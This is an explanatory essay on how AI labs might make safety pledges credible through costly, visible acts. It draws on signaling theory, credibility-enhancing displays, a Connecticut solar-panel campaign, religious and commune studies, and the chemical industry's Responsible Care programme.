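# How AI labs can make safety commitments credible through costly, visible action

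## Why visible, costly action can persuade where promises do not

AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that develop the most capable AI models. Their leaders have warned that the technology could do serious harm, and the labs have promised to handle it with care. Some of these promises are general pledges. Others are safety frameworks, which are published policies on which safeguards a model's dangerous capabilities require. Outsiders can do little to check whether the labs keep these promises, because test results and arguments over launch dates mostly stay inside the company.

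Several groups still have to form a view. Governments decide how far to let the labs regulate themselves. Rival labs decide whether they can risk slowing down, which depends partly on whether they expect others to. Employees, many of whom could easily work elsewhere, decide whether to stay. A written pledge is poor evidence for any of them, because a careless lab can publish the same text as a careful one just as easily, hoping that regulators and recruits will believe it.

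Economists, political scientists and anthropologists have all studied versions of this problem, mostly without AI in mind. They broadly agree that people give more weight to an act if it would be foolish for someone who did not believe what they were saying. But an act can be very expensive and still persuade nobody, and the theory specifies fairly precisely when that happens.

### When talk is enough

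Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make and break without penalty. Such talk can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the sender reports only a range that contains the true value. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the sender's talk can convey.

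A simple example shows why a lab's word alone conveys little. Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the lab knows the number but a regulator does not. The regulator wants to act on the true figure, while the lab wants the regulator to act as if it were 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the figure the regulator acts on and the one that side wants. The lab cannot credibly report 0.6, because a lab whose true figure was 0.5 would also report 0.6. The most it can credibly say is whether the figure is below or above 0.3, and the regulator then acts on the midpoint of that range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A lab at exactly 0.3 wants the regulator to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason to prefer either message, and labs on either side of 0.3 have no reason to lie. If the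 lab wants the regulator to overshoot by 0.25 or more, no message carries any information.

Safety pledges usually sit at the bad end of this scale. Careful and careless labs both want outsiders to think them careful, so both make the same pledges, and outsiders can't use the pledges to tell them apart. Talk works much better between an engineer and a colleague who both want a working model. If one says that a test failed, the other has no reason to ask for proof.

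Rosenstock (2023) concluded in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that AI developers' explicit statements of ethical commitment "do not and cannot on their own serve as signals of ethical intent". They could do so only if, across the industry, the firms that made them behaved better than those that did not. Rosenstock also warned that once firms learn that a statement or score earns them credit, they have a reason to produce it for the credit, which weakens any link it had with good conduct.

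### What makes an act hard to fake

The standard account of why costly action can persuade comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be. They can infer it from a diploma, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that studying is so much harder for unproductive people that the higher wage would not make it worthwhile for them. Earning the diploma is then a costly signal, an act that reveals a hidden trait or intention because anyone faking it would lose more than they gained.

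In general, a costly act can persuade when a sincere sender's net cost is smaller than the gain from being believed, and an insincere sender's is larger. Net cost is the cost of the act minus whatever the sender values in the act itself, and sincere and insincere senders differ in how much they value it.

Suppose two labs look identical from outside (the figures here are invented). Each would gain $300 million, through contracts and easier hiring, if outsiders believed that it puts safety first. Holding back a new model for some months would cost either lab $500 million in lost sales. One lab cares about safety and values the reduction in risk at $250 million. Its net cost is therefore $250 million, which is less than the $300 million it would gain, so it delays. The other lab puts no value on the reduced risk and would lose $500 million to gain $300 million, so it releases its model without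 delay. Because only the lab that cares about safety delays, outsiders can tell the two apart.

The length of the delay matters a good deal:

| Lost sales from the delay | Safety-minded lab's result | Indifferent lab's result | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | +$350m | +$100m | Both |
| $500m | +$50m | −$200m | Only the safety-minded lab |
| $600m | −$50m | −$300m | Neither |

A delay distinguishes a lab that means its safety commitment from one that is indifferent to safety only if it costs between $300 million and $550 million. The indifferent lab would copy a cheaper delay, and a more expensive one would be too much even for the committed lab.

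The $200 million delay would still be some evidence that a lab is careful. Outsiders who know that careless labs copy it will give less credit for it, so some careless labs will stop copying it. Suppose that half of all labs are careful and that the gain from trust rises in proportion to outsiders' confidence that a lab is careful. The process then settles where half of the careless labs delay, and a delay raises outsiders' confidence from one half to two thirds. At that point trust is worth two thirds of $300 million, which is exactly what the delay costs. Much of the real evidence about labs is probably similar and should change an observer's confidence somewhat.

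The example also assumes that both labs gain equally from trust, which may be its weakest point. A careless lab might gain more, because it can use the freedom that comes with trust to cut corners. If trust were worth $600 million to the careless lab and still $300 million to the careful one, a delay would have to cost more than $600 million to deter the careless lab, but the careful lab would drop out at $550 million. No delay would then separate them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, found an extreme form of this problem when they asked how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more from lulling its adversaries than a restrained one does, so it will match any sacrifice the restrained state is willing to make. The problem is milder for companies, since courts and regulators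 keep their power over a lab they trust, but the same logic applies wherever trust gives a lab more freedom to act.

### Credibility-enhancing displays

In a 2009 paper in *Evolution and Human Behavior*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich asked why people who learn from others should care so much about what those others do, when speech is a much faster way to pass on a belief.

In one of Henrich's examples, someone tells you that a certain kind of mushroom is good to eat. He may believe it, or he may want you to leave a better kind for him. If he then eats one himself, you have much better evidence that he believes it. A sincere believer gets a meal and expects no harm, while someone who thought the mushroom was poisonous would expect to be poisoned. Henrich called this kind of act a credibility-enhancing display, or CRED. It would be costly for someone who did not hold the belief they profess,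 so it shows observers that they hold it.

Henrich gave an evolutionary reason why people should demand such displays. A learner who only copied what others did was fairly safe from manipulation, since the people being copied had to live with the results of their own behaviour. Language removed that protection, because a speaker could spread a belief he did not hold while giving up almost nothing. Prestigious people, whom others are keenest to learn from, had the best opportunities to do this. Learners who believed what they were told would have been exploited or become ill more often than those who waited to see the speaker act on it, so natural selection would have favoured those who waited.

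He used the idea to explain practices as strange as martyrdom and animal sacrifice. In his mathematical model, a belief and a costly practice can sustain each other. People who see others perform the practice conclude that the belief must be serious, and they adopt it. The practice then no longer seems too costly, so they perform it too, in front of the next set of learners. If the displays stop, people have only words to pass the belief on, and it tends to fade. The evolutionary history in this account is hard to test, but a field study of solar panels in Connecticut tested its prediction about present-day behaviour.

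The theories of CREDs and signaling overlap, and one lab's delay could be an example of either, but they define success differently. A signal succeeds if observers read the sender correctly and treat it accordingly, for instance by giving a careful lab a contract, whereas a CRED succeeds only if observers adopt the belief themselves. The head of a rival lab might watch a competitor give up $500 million and conclude that its managers are sincere but wrong. The rival would then still go after the customers, even though Spence's condition was fully met.

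For one lab's restraint to spread, rival labs must change their minds about the danger, or at least about what other labs will do. Labs are at a disadvantage in persuading others because observers can see them rapidly building the technology they describe as dangerous. The labs answer that it is better for careful people to be at the front, but a lab that believed none of this could give the same answer.

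### Four ways to pay

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that costs nothing now but will cost something if it breaks its word. It sinks a cost when it spends money up front that it cannot recover whatever happens later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that these signals differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on what the sender does afterwards. Quek named the two remaining combinations installment costs, which fall in the future whatever the sender does, and reducible costs, which the sender pays at once but can earn back by keeping its word.

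In 2023 CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied all four types of costly signal to AI. A public commitment to test models ties a developer's hands, because breaking it would bring embarrassment or a lawsuit. Building large testing facilities is a sunk cost. Installment costs include tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres, which have to be kept running year after year. Reducible costs include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. The developer spends the money at the start and can recoup some of it later if it builds products that depend on that understanding.

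Escrow, which Patell and Guest discuss for states, is a clearer example of a reducible cost. The sender hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps the commitment. A lab could in principle leave $500 million with a trustee, who would return it once auditors confirmed that the lab had followed its safety framework. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising mechanisms because the penalty does not depend on anyone being angry about the breach. They also concede that this kind of escrow has little precedent and that the sum might have to be enormous.

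Tying hands works only if some audience wants to punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited. Labs have a similar problem. If a lab promises to hold back a model and then releases it, its customers get a better product and its shareholders get the revenue, so the punishment has to come from regulators, courts or the lab's own staff. Quek points out a different flaw in installment costs. The sender can stop incurring them unless it is locked in, so it may also need to tie its hands to make the later installments believable.

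Real acts usually combine several mechanisms. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, where the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A lab that announces a delay loses sales it will never get back and puts its reputation at risk if it quietly ships early.

Quek tested how ordinary people react to each mechanism, in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Everyone read about a country that threatens war unless a neighbour withdraws from disputed territory. Quek varied the kind of cost attached to the threat and its size, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and asked how likely the country was to carry the threat out. These are the average answers, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely):

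| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With sunk costs and tied hands, a large cost increased credibility but a small one did not. Scores were lower with a small cost than with none, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve, though the difference could be due to chance. Installment costs had little effect, and the difference between a high cost and none could well be chance. Only reducible costs increased credibility at both the low and high levels. If labs are like countries in this respect, token sacrifices will do little to make their commitments credible.

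These results may not apply to AI labs, because the participants were judging a threat of war, while a lab that promises restraint is trying to reassure people. The four groups in the "no cost" column also all read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their averages run from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone moved people nearly as much as the biggest change in cost did. Comparisons along a row are therefore safer than comparisons down a column.

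People also believed costless threats more than the theory predicts. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a costless threat found it credible. In Quek's earlier games, published in 2016, senders behaved much as Spence would expect, paying more readily when they had more resolve, but receivers gave way about as often whether or not the sender had paid. So a lab's costly action can reflect real commitment and still fail to persuade its audience.

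### Does an honest lab have to suffer?

How much a lab has lost is a poor measure of its sincerity, as Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. For a signal to be credible, a dishonest sender must stand to lose by sending it, but an honest sender need not lose anything. Someone who eats a mushroom to show that it is safe loses nothing if it is. Similarly, a lab can sign an enforceable contract with a ruinous penalty for skipping safety tests and lose nothing if it never skips one. Conversely, a painful loss shows nothing about a lab's beliefs if any firm in its position would have taken it.

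The objection is right in principle, but in practice it helps honest senders less than they might hope. Yoder compared signals of resolve, which show that a state will fight, with signals of reassurance, which show that it means no harm. Resolved states can often bind themselves to their threats without sacrificing anything, because they fully intend to carry them out. Reassurance usually does require a sacrifice, since a peaceful state that cuts its army to calm one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others. Yoder also cites experiments on public promises in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all.

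A lab that promises restraint is trying to reassure people, but holding back a model sends customers to rivals, some of whom may care less about safety. This hurts a sincere lab as well as an insincere one. Sincere labs will therefore be tempted to make only small gestures, which a careless lab can copy.

Yoder warns that rising states tend to cooperate while others can still punish them, whatever their real aims, so their good behaviour under that threat is a poor guide to what they will do once it is gone. Patell and Guest make the related point that the people in charge can be replaced or come to want different things. When a lab holds back while it is small and dependent on the goodwill of a few safety-minded backers, outsiders learn something about its managers at that time, but rather less about what the same company will do with a large lead, new owners or a different chief executive.

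### Five questions to ask of any costly act

The theory suggests some fairly concrete things to look for, whether the actor is a homeowner with solar panels or a lab that turns down a contract.

1. What did the act cost, and who paid? Money lost by a company is a different thing from shares that a founder gives up, and different again from months of waiting imposed on customers. The size of the payer matters too: a sum that looks vast to a journalist may be small change to a lab that raises tens of billions of dollars.
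2. Who could see the cost? A sacrifice known only to the board cannot move a rival or a junior engineer. Wide visibility has a further effect, through second-order beliefs, which are what one person believes about what another believes. A lab may slow down only if it thinks that the other labs also took the act seriously.
3. Would a firm that did not believe the words have done it anyway? A delay may have saved scarce computing power, or covered for an unfinished product. Presenting an act done for other reasons, or not really done, as a sacrifice for safety is safety-washing.
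4. What did rivals do next?
5. What did the lab's own staff do next? They may stay, leave, or press for more. They also see things that outsiders cannot, so their reaction is some evidence of whether the act was genuine.

The question about other motives is often the hardest for outsiders to answer. Yoder describes the same problem between states, where a government with hostile aims has every reason to present its cooperation as coming from the motives its counterpart cares about most.

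The question about rivals matters most for whether restraint can spread, and it is the easiest to get wrong. Rosenstock suggests that well-meaning companies could use their position as technological leaders to create a norm among their competitors, meaning a shared sense of what firms in a group commonly do or ought to do. If that works, rivals will act differently after a costly display, but they may also do so for unrelated reasons. Suppose that one lab holds back a model because tests show it to be good at hacking, and two others do the same within three months. The timing alone can't show whether they followed the leader, built models of similar strength at about the same time and were alarmed by similar tests, or held back because a law was about to require it of all three and the first lab simply moved early.

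Some evidence can help distinguish one lab's influence on a rival from both labs responding to the same events. Influence is more likely if the rival changed plans it had already announced, or copied arbitrary details that no law or shared danger would have dictated. The evidence is stronger still if the rival made a real sacrifice of its own and people inside it say the first lab's act settled the argument. A rival that faced the same shock and did not act is also informative. There are only a handful of leading labs, so none of this will amount to a controlled comparison.

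## Solar panels in Connecticut: advocates who bought what they recommended

Between 2012 and 2015, dozens of towns in Connecticut ran much the same campaign for rooftop solar panels, each with a local volunteer to promote it. About a third of the volunteers bought panels through the campaign themselves, so the campaign is a good test of whether an advocate's own behaviour changes what other people do.

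Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues studied a solar panel campaign in 58 Connecticut towns with a total of 1.4 million residents (*Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, 2018). Volunteers who had installed panels through the campaign recruited 62.8% more residents than volunteers who had not.

### How the campaign worked

Solarize campaigns combined local persuasion with a discount. Gillingham (2017), who led the research project behind them, explains in *The Influence of Novel Behavioral Strategies* that a standard campaign lasted about 20 weeks and that every customer in a town paid less as more households signed up. The average campaign added more than 35 installations per town and lowered prices by 20%.

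The volunteers, known as solar ambassadors, canvassed their towns and hosted events (Walsh, *How 'credibility-enhancing displays' can boost sales and drive people to action*). Organisers recruited mainly elected officials, town managers and members of clean energy task forces, because such people know a lot of their neighbours. They did not choose ambassadors for owning panels, and *Want to nudge others to install solar?* (Dennehy, 2018) reports that only 32.7% of the ambassadors installed them through the programme.

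Only 0.4% of American households had solar panels in 2014, according to Walsh. David Rand, who co-wrote the study, told Walsh that such low adoption rules out the usual way of getting people to cooperate, which is to tell them that their neighbours already do. That works for voting or saving energy, but there is no social pressure to draw on when hardly anyone does something or thinks they should. The first AI lab to slow down for safety is in a similar position, since it can't point to other labs that already have.

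The ambassador's household paid for the panels, and the neighbours could see them on the roof. After subsidies, most buyers could expect to save more than they had spent within a few years. The purchase was therefore a credibility-enhancing display in Henrich's sense, because it cost a believer little in the long run but would have been foolish for somebody who privately thought solar was a waste of money.

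### Using roofs to separate cause from coincidence

An enthusiastic ambassador might buy panels and also knock on more doors. A good local installer might persuade both the ambassador and the neighbours. In either case, the ambassador's purchase would be correlated with more sales without causing them.

Kraft-Todd and colleagues dealt with this using instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that affects whether the ambassador installs panels but has no other influence on the neighbours. They used the suitability of the ambassador's roof, which an assessor can judge. The roof's structure and shading do not depend on how hard its owner campaigns.

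In a near-final draft of their paper, which uses field data from 56 towns, Kraft-Todd and colleagues report that a suitable roof raised an ambassador's chance of installing by about 60 percentage points. Their estimates imply that towns whose ambassador had a suitable roof saw about 16 more installations than the rest. If the roof affected sales only through the ambassador's decision to install, those 16 came from the 60% of ambassadors whose decision depended on it, so each ambassador's purchase led to 16 ÷ 0.6, or about 27, installations. A simple comparison of ambassadors who installed with those who did not gave about 19. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 45 for the first estimate and from 4 to 34 for the second. Ambassadors who installed probably did cause more sales, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

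In the draft, the plain comparison holds up after adjusting for the number of suitable homes in each town. This partly addresses the possible objection that ambassadors and their neighbours are both less likely to have sunny roofs in a heavily wooded town.

A harder problem is that the roof check can't show why the purchase worked, because a suitable roof would have brought other advantages along with credibility. An ambassador who has been through an installation can answer practical questions about it. The panels themselves also attract buyers. Gillingham's team found that, over six months, a single solar roof raised the average number of installations within half a mile by nearly 50%, and by more if people could see the panels from the street. The group discount may have played a part too, since an ambassador who had signed up stood to save money if others joined.

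### The overheard conversation

Kraft-Todd and colleagues ran three preregistered survey experiments to isolate the effect of credibility. They recruited 1,805 people in total through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned what each person read about the ambassador.

In the first experiment, 200 people read about Solarize and then read an appeal from an ambassador who either had or had not installed panels through it. They rated how likely they would be to install panels themselves, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.06 when the ambassador had installed panels and 3.97 when he had not. The gap is three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a change of a few words in the ambassador's description. Participants never saw a panel and couldn't ask the ambassador anything, so seeing panels on roofs and getting practical advice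 cannot explain the gap.

The participants also rated how strongly they thought the ambassador believed in the programme's benefits. These second-order beliefs statistically accounted for 97% of the effect. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who already liked solar may have assumed that the ambassador did too.

The second experiment was a much better test. Kraft-Todd and colleagues again told 399 people whether the ambassador had installed panels. They also told them that they had accidentally overheard the ambassador speaking in confidence, and that he had expressed either a good or a bad opinion of residential solar. These are the average ratings:

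| | Privately thinks solar is worthwhile | Privately thinks it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Ambassador installed | about 5.5 | 2.46 |
| Ambassador did not install | 4.89 | about 2.3 |

(The draft reports two of these averages directly. The two approximate ones follow from its overall averages if the four groups were of equal size.)

An advocate who believed in solar panels but had not bought them was twice as persuasive as one who had bought them but did not believe in them. The buyer had spent thousands of dollars on a visible display, but this made him hardly any more persuasive once people knew what he really thought. Overall, the advocate's overheard opinion made a difference of 1.86 standard deviations, while the purchase made a difference of 0.25, a third of the purchase's effect in the first experiment.

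This result also counts against two other explanations. People might have ignored ambassadors who recommended panels without buying any because they dislike hypocrites, or they might have taken an ambassador's purchase as a sign that solar was becoming common. If either explanation were right, an ambassador who bought panels without believing in them should have been more persuasive than one who believed in them but had none, but he was far less persuasive.

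Kraft-Todd and colleagues compared the two experiments and estimated that second-order beliefs explain 59% of the effect of installing. This figure is more trustworthy than the 97% because it rests on random assignment. The rest of the effect may be because some participants did not entirely trust what they had overheard, or because a purchase also persuades people in some other way.

Even so, a costly act persuades people mostly because they infer from it that the actor believes what they say. If leaked messages show an AI lab's executives laughing at the dangers they describe in public, an expensive delay will persuade few people. Conversely, a lab might earn a good deal of trust without any great sacrifice if outsiders could listen to its leaders arguing in private. But the ambassador did not know anyone was listening, and a lab that invites people to listen has every reason to put on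 a show, so costly acts are still needed.

In the third experiment, 1,206 people read about one of four behaviours that were rarer or less expected than solar: wearing a face mask when ill, replacing a lawn with more sustainable ground cover, buying carbon offsets for flights, and buying only used goods. An organiser who practised the behaviour was again more persuasive, with no sign that the effect differed among the four. The effect was a third of a standard deviation, less than half the effect for solar. Only the field study counted actual purchases, since all three experiments measured what people said they would do.

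### Beliefs that nobody can easily check

A household that installs solar panels can check the ambassador's claims against its electricity bill. Outsiders cannot check a lab's warnings about future AI this way, at least not before it is too late to matter. Religious belief is the extreme case of a claim that observers have to take on trust, and researchers have studied CREDs more in religion than in any other area.

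*This fascinating concept could help us better understand why belief in God* (Dolan, 2017) describes two studies in which Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester asked a total of 316 Americans about their upbringing. They measured how much religious talk people had grown up with and how far their parents had acted on their faith, for example by treating others fairly because their religion taught them to. When they entered both measures into the same statistical model, only the parents' actions had predictive power. Lanman warned that adults' memories of their parents may not be reliable, and that establishing cause would take more experiments.

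A larger study, *The Origins of Religious Disbelief* (Gervais, Najle and Caluori, 2021), found a similar result. It compared four possible sources of disbelief in a nationally representative sample of 1,417 Americans. Having seen few credible displays of faith in childhood was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.28, followed by a reflective style of thinking at 0.13. Feeling secure in life predicted essentially nothing. In their model, an otherwise typical person who had seen the fewest displays had a 31% chance of being an atheist, compared with 20% for one with the highest score for reflection. But Gervais and colleagues point out that a tendency towards religion may be partly inherited, in which case devout parents would tend to have devout children even if the children learned nothing from watching them.

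Experiments could settle this. In the most relevant one, *CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals* (2018), Turpin, Andersen and Lanman gave 185 Irish Catholics one of three news articles: one about a clergyman who died for others, one about unrepentant sexual abuse by clergy and the Church's complicity in it, or one about cookery. They then measured belief in four ways, including a test of how quickly people sorted religious words as "real" or "imaginary". Neither the sacrifice article nor the abuse article had a significant effect on any of the four measures. However, parents' displays of faith in childhood predicted all three measures that asked people directly about their religion.

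The experiment could have missed a small effect. The participants had also remained Catholic through two decades of scandals, so they may have had practice at explaining away bad news. Still, Turpin and colleagues' preferred reading is plausible. They think displays shape belief as they build up over years, and that a single display does little to people who have already made up their minds. This would apply to the heads of rival labs, who have mostly made up theirs.

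### Sacrifice inside a group

Solar ambassadors and parents are individuals, but communes are organisations whose members need to know who will do their share of the work and who only wants the benefits. Rules that require sacrifice might help, because people who don't believe in the project will not put up with them.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They counted the sacrifices each commune required, from giving up coffee, meat or jewellery to celibacy and handing over one's belongings. Sosis and Alcorta (2003) report the detailed results in their review, *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred*. The 30 religious communes imposed an average of seven requirements, and the 53 secular communes imposed an average of three. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but the number of requirements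 made no detectable difference to how long secular communes lasted.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that costly rules will hold a company to its mission. Sosis and Alcorta suggest that religious rules work better than secular ones because they rest on claims nobody can disprove, whereas members can examine the case for a secular rule and reject it. A lab's safety rules are secular, and its engineers can and do argue about whether a given danger is real.

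The commune evidence also has problems. Sosis and Bressler worked from historians' accounts, and a commune that survived for decades may have left a fuller record of its rules. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, tested the broader idea that religion keeps communes alive. They followed 454 American communes from 1995 to 2000 and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival after adjusting for other factors. Communes were more likely to survive if they were larger or older, or owned their land. The study mainly tested religion itself, so the finding about strict rules could still be right, but it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

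### From neighbours to companies

One difference between AI labs and solar ambassadors is that a lab's motives affect how convincing its actions are. According to Dennehy, ambassadors who bought panels were more persuasive whether they had done so for the environment or to save money. Neighbours wanted to know whether panels were worth buying, and a purchase made purely to save money is excellent evidence that they are. Outsiders want to know whether a lab will put safety ahead of profit, and a delay that is profitable for the lab is no evidence that it will.

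Public good deeds invite this suspicion even when they are sincere. *Virtue Discounting*, a study of how people judge those who do good in public, notes that others can learn from a good example only if they see it, but are less inclined to attribute it to virtue when it is done in view. The study also reports that observers think better of someone who seems to be trying to set a norm and worse of someone who seems to be after a reputation, which suggests a partial solution. A lab trying to win customers and sell shares will find it hard to look as if it is trying to set a norm.

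People who campaign on climate change face the same suspicion. Kraft-Todd and colleagues cite Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber, who reported in 2016 that statements about climate researchers' own carbon footprints affect the researchers' credibility and the impact of their advice. In 2019 the same three reported that such statements also affect whether audiences support climate policies. AI labs are even more open to this suspicion because they sell the technology they warn about.

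The biggest difference is what happens to those who follow the example. A neighbour who joined Solarize got cheap panels and helped lower the price for everyone else. A rival lab that copies a delay loses sales, and even if it believes the first lab is sincere, it can take that lab's customers instead. Being believed was almost all an ambassador needed to persuade others, but a lab needs more than that to get its rivals to follow.

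*Explaining costly religious practices* says that learners in Henrich's model tend to copy traits that are common and that belong to successful people. If a lab holds back and then loses its lead, its restraint is uncommon and the lab is not obviously successful, so rivals may admire it but copy somebody else. On this view, restraint is most likely to spread when a lab can hold back and still stay near the front, but sceptics will then say that the lab gave up very little.

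It is unclear whose belief a lab's action reveals. An ambassador's purchase of solar panels tells you something about what that person believes, but a lab's decision to delay may reflect a worried chief executive, a cautious lawyer or a compromise that half the board regretted. Given the second solar experiment, outsiders would probably give great weight to what people inside the company say when they are not speaking for it. A lab with thousands of employees would struggle to keep up a pretence, but a few dissenters could also easily make a sincere act less convincing.

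Employees are also the audience most like the neighbours in Connecticut. They know their leaders, or at least work near them, and can watch what they do over months and years. Unlike rival labs, they do not gain market share if their own lab holds back. If costly action works for labs as it did for solar advocates, it should affect a lab's own staff earlier and more strongly than its rivals.

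## Responsible Care: the chemical industry's safety promise

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry, because most people saw little difference between chemical companies. In the United States, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%.

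No company could repair that reputation alone. In October 1989 the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, a joint programme that had begun in Canada a few years earlier. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, and other industries had copied it. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

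American factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could compare companies that had made the promise with companies that had not, a comparison that is possible in few other industries.

### What members undertook

The association's member companies, about 180 in all, had to adopt Responsible Care or leave. They accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices, ranging from preventing pollution to talking with neighbouring communities.

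King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes covered procedures and left results to each company. For instance, a member had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own target and could meet the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress on a form that its chief executive signed, and nobody from outside checked the answers.

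The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote their paper. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far companies can punish one another.

A chief executive's signature could not bind a company to the codes, because nobody was in a position to catch a false answer. An indifferent company could pay a membership fee, fill in an annual form, and get the same badge as one that spent a great deal on following the codes.

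### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal database of factories' reported emissions, to follow 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals that trigger an emergency response in smaller spills, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much each plant would be expected to pollute given its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far above or below that estimate it was.

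Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simplest analysis they improved more slowly. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between firms, but that test had little statistical power because few firms joined or left during those years.

The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions. But non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with about 2 for members.

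King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have contributed to the change among non-members, who were often the members' rivals, by turning public attention towards firms that had not joined. Another possible explanation is the emissions database, which began in 1987 and gave campaigners figures to use against any polluter.

A firm might also join because it has a pollution problem, which makes it harder to compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* dealt with this using instrumental variables, the method that Kraft-Todd and colleagues applied to the ambassadors' roofs. A company joins on behalf of all its plants at once, so the study used conditions at its other plants to predict whether a given plant would be in the programme. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey would give Dow Chemical more reason to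 join. If it joined, its plant in Louisiana would become a member's plant too, although nothing in Louisiana had changed.

Their final analysis, from 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of cuts.

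The size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft covering 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could not distinguish the average effect from zero, and their 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase. The method also assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another, which may be wrong if a company's engineers share designs. Still, neither version gives reason to think that membership reduced pollution on average.

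Membership does, however, appear to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66. Even that smaller reduction would have saved about $180 million a year.

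One possible reason the programme prevented accidents but not pollution is that pollution mostly harms other people, while an explosion can wreck a company's own plant and kill its workers. Managers therefore had good reason to follow sound advice on preventing accidents, whether or not anyone was watching. If this explanation is right, unenforced promises by AI labs should work best against failures that would hurt the labs themselves, such as the theft of a model, and worst against harms to outsiders.

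### Why the badge attracted dirtier firms

King and Lenox found that firms with higher emissions than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, as were firms in the more polluting branches. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that an offer attracts the people or firms the organiser least wants.

Suppose membership costs any firm $1 million a year, but saves a clean firm $500,000 and a dirty firm $3 million. The clean firm saves less because it already gets on well with regulators and neighbours, while the dirty firm faces lawsuits and protests. Only the dirty firm joins, because only it saves more than it pays. The same problem arises when a careless AI lab gains more from being trusted than a careful one does.

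Membership in Responsible Care is valuable to a dirty firm only while outsiders cannot tell members apart. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen. After an accident, a member can say that it was following accepted practice, and once outside pressure eases, it may put less effort into cleaning up. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that firms can free ride because the whole industry shares the damage when one firm behaves badly, which leaves each firm with too little reason to behave well.

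The evidence for adverse selection is mixed. Most early members belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, so they can't have joined for the badge. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. But firms that joined between 1991 and 1996, when the badge was available, were also dirtier than those that stayed out.

Large companies and well-known companies were also more likely to be members. They had the most to lose from the industry's poor reputation. Some of them probably meant what they signed, but outsiders couldn't tell which ones from membership alone.

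### What changed when inspectors arrived

In response to Lenox's criticism, the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member of Responsible Care needed certification from an independent auditor.

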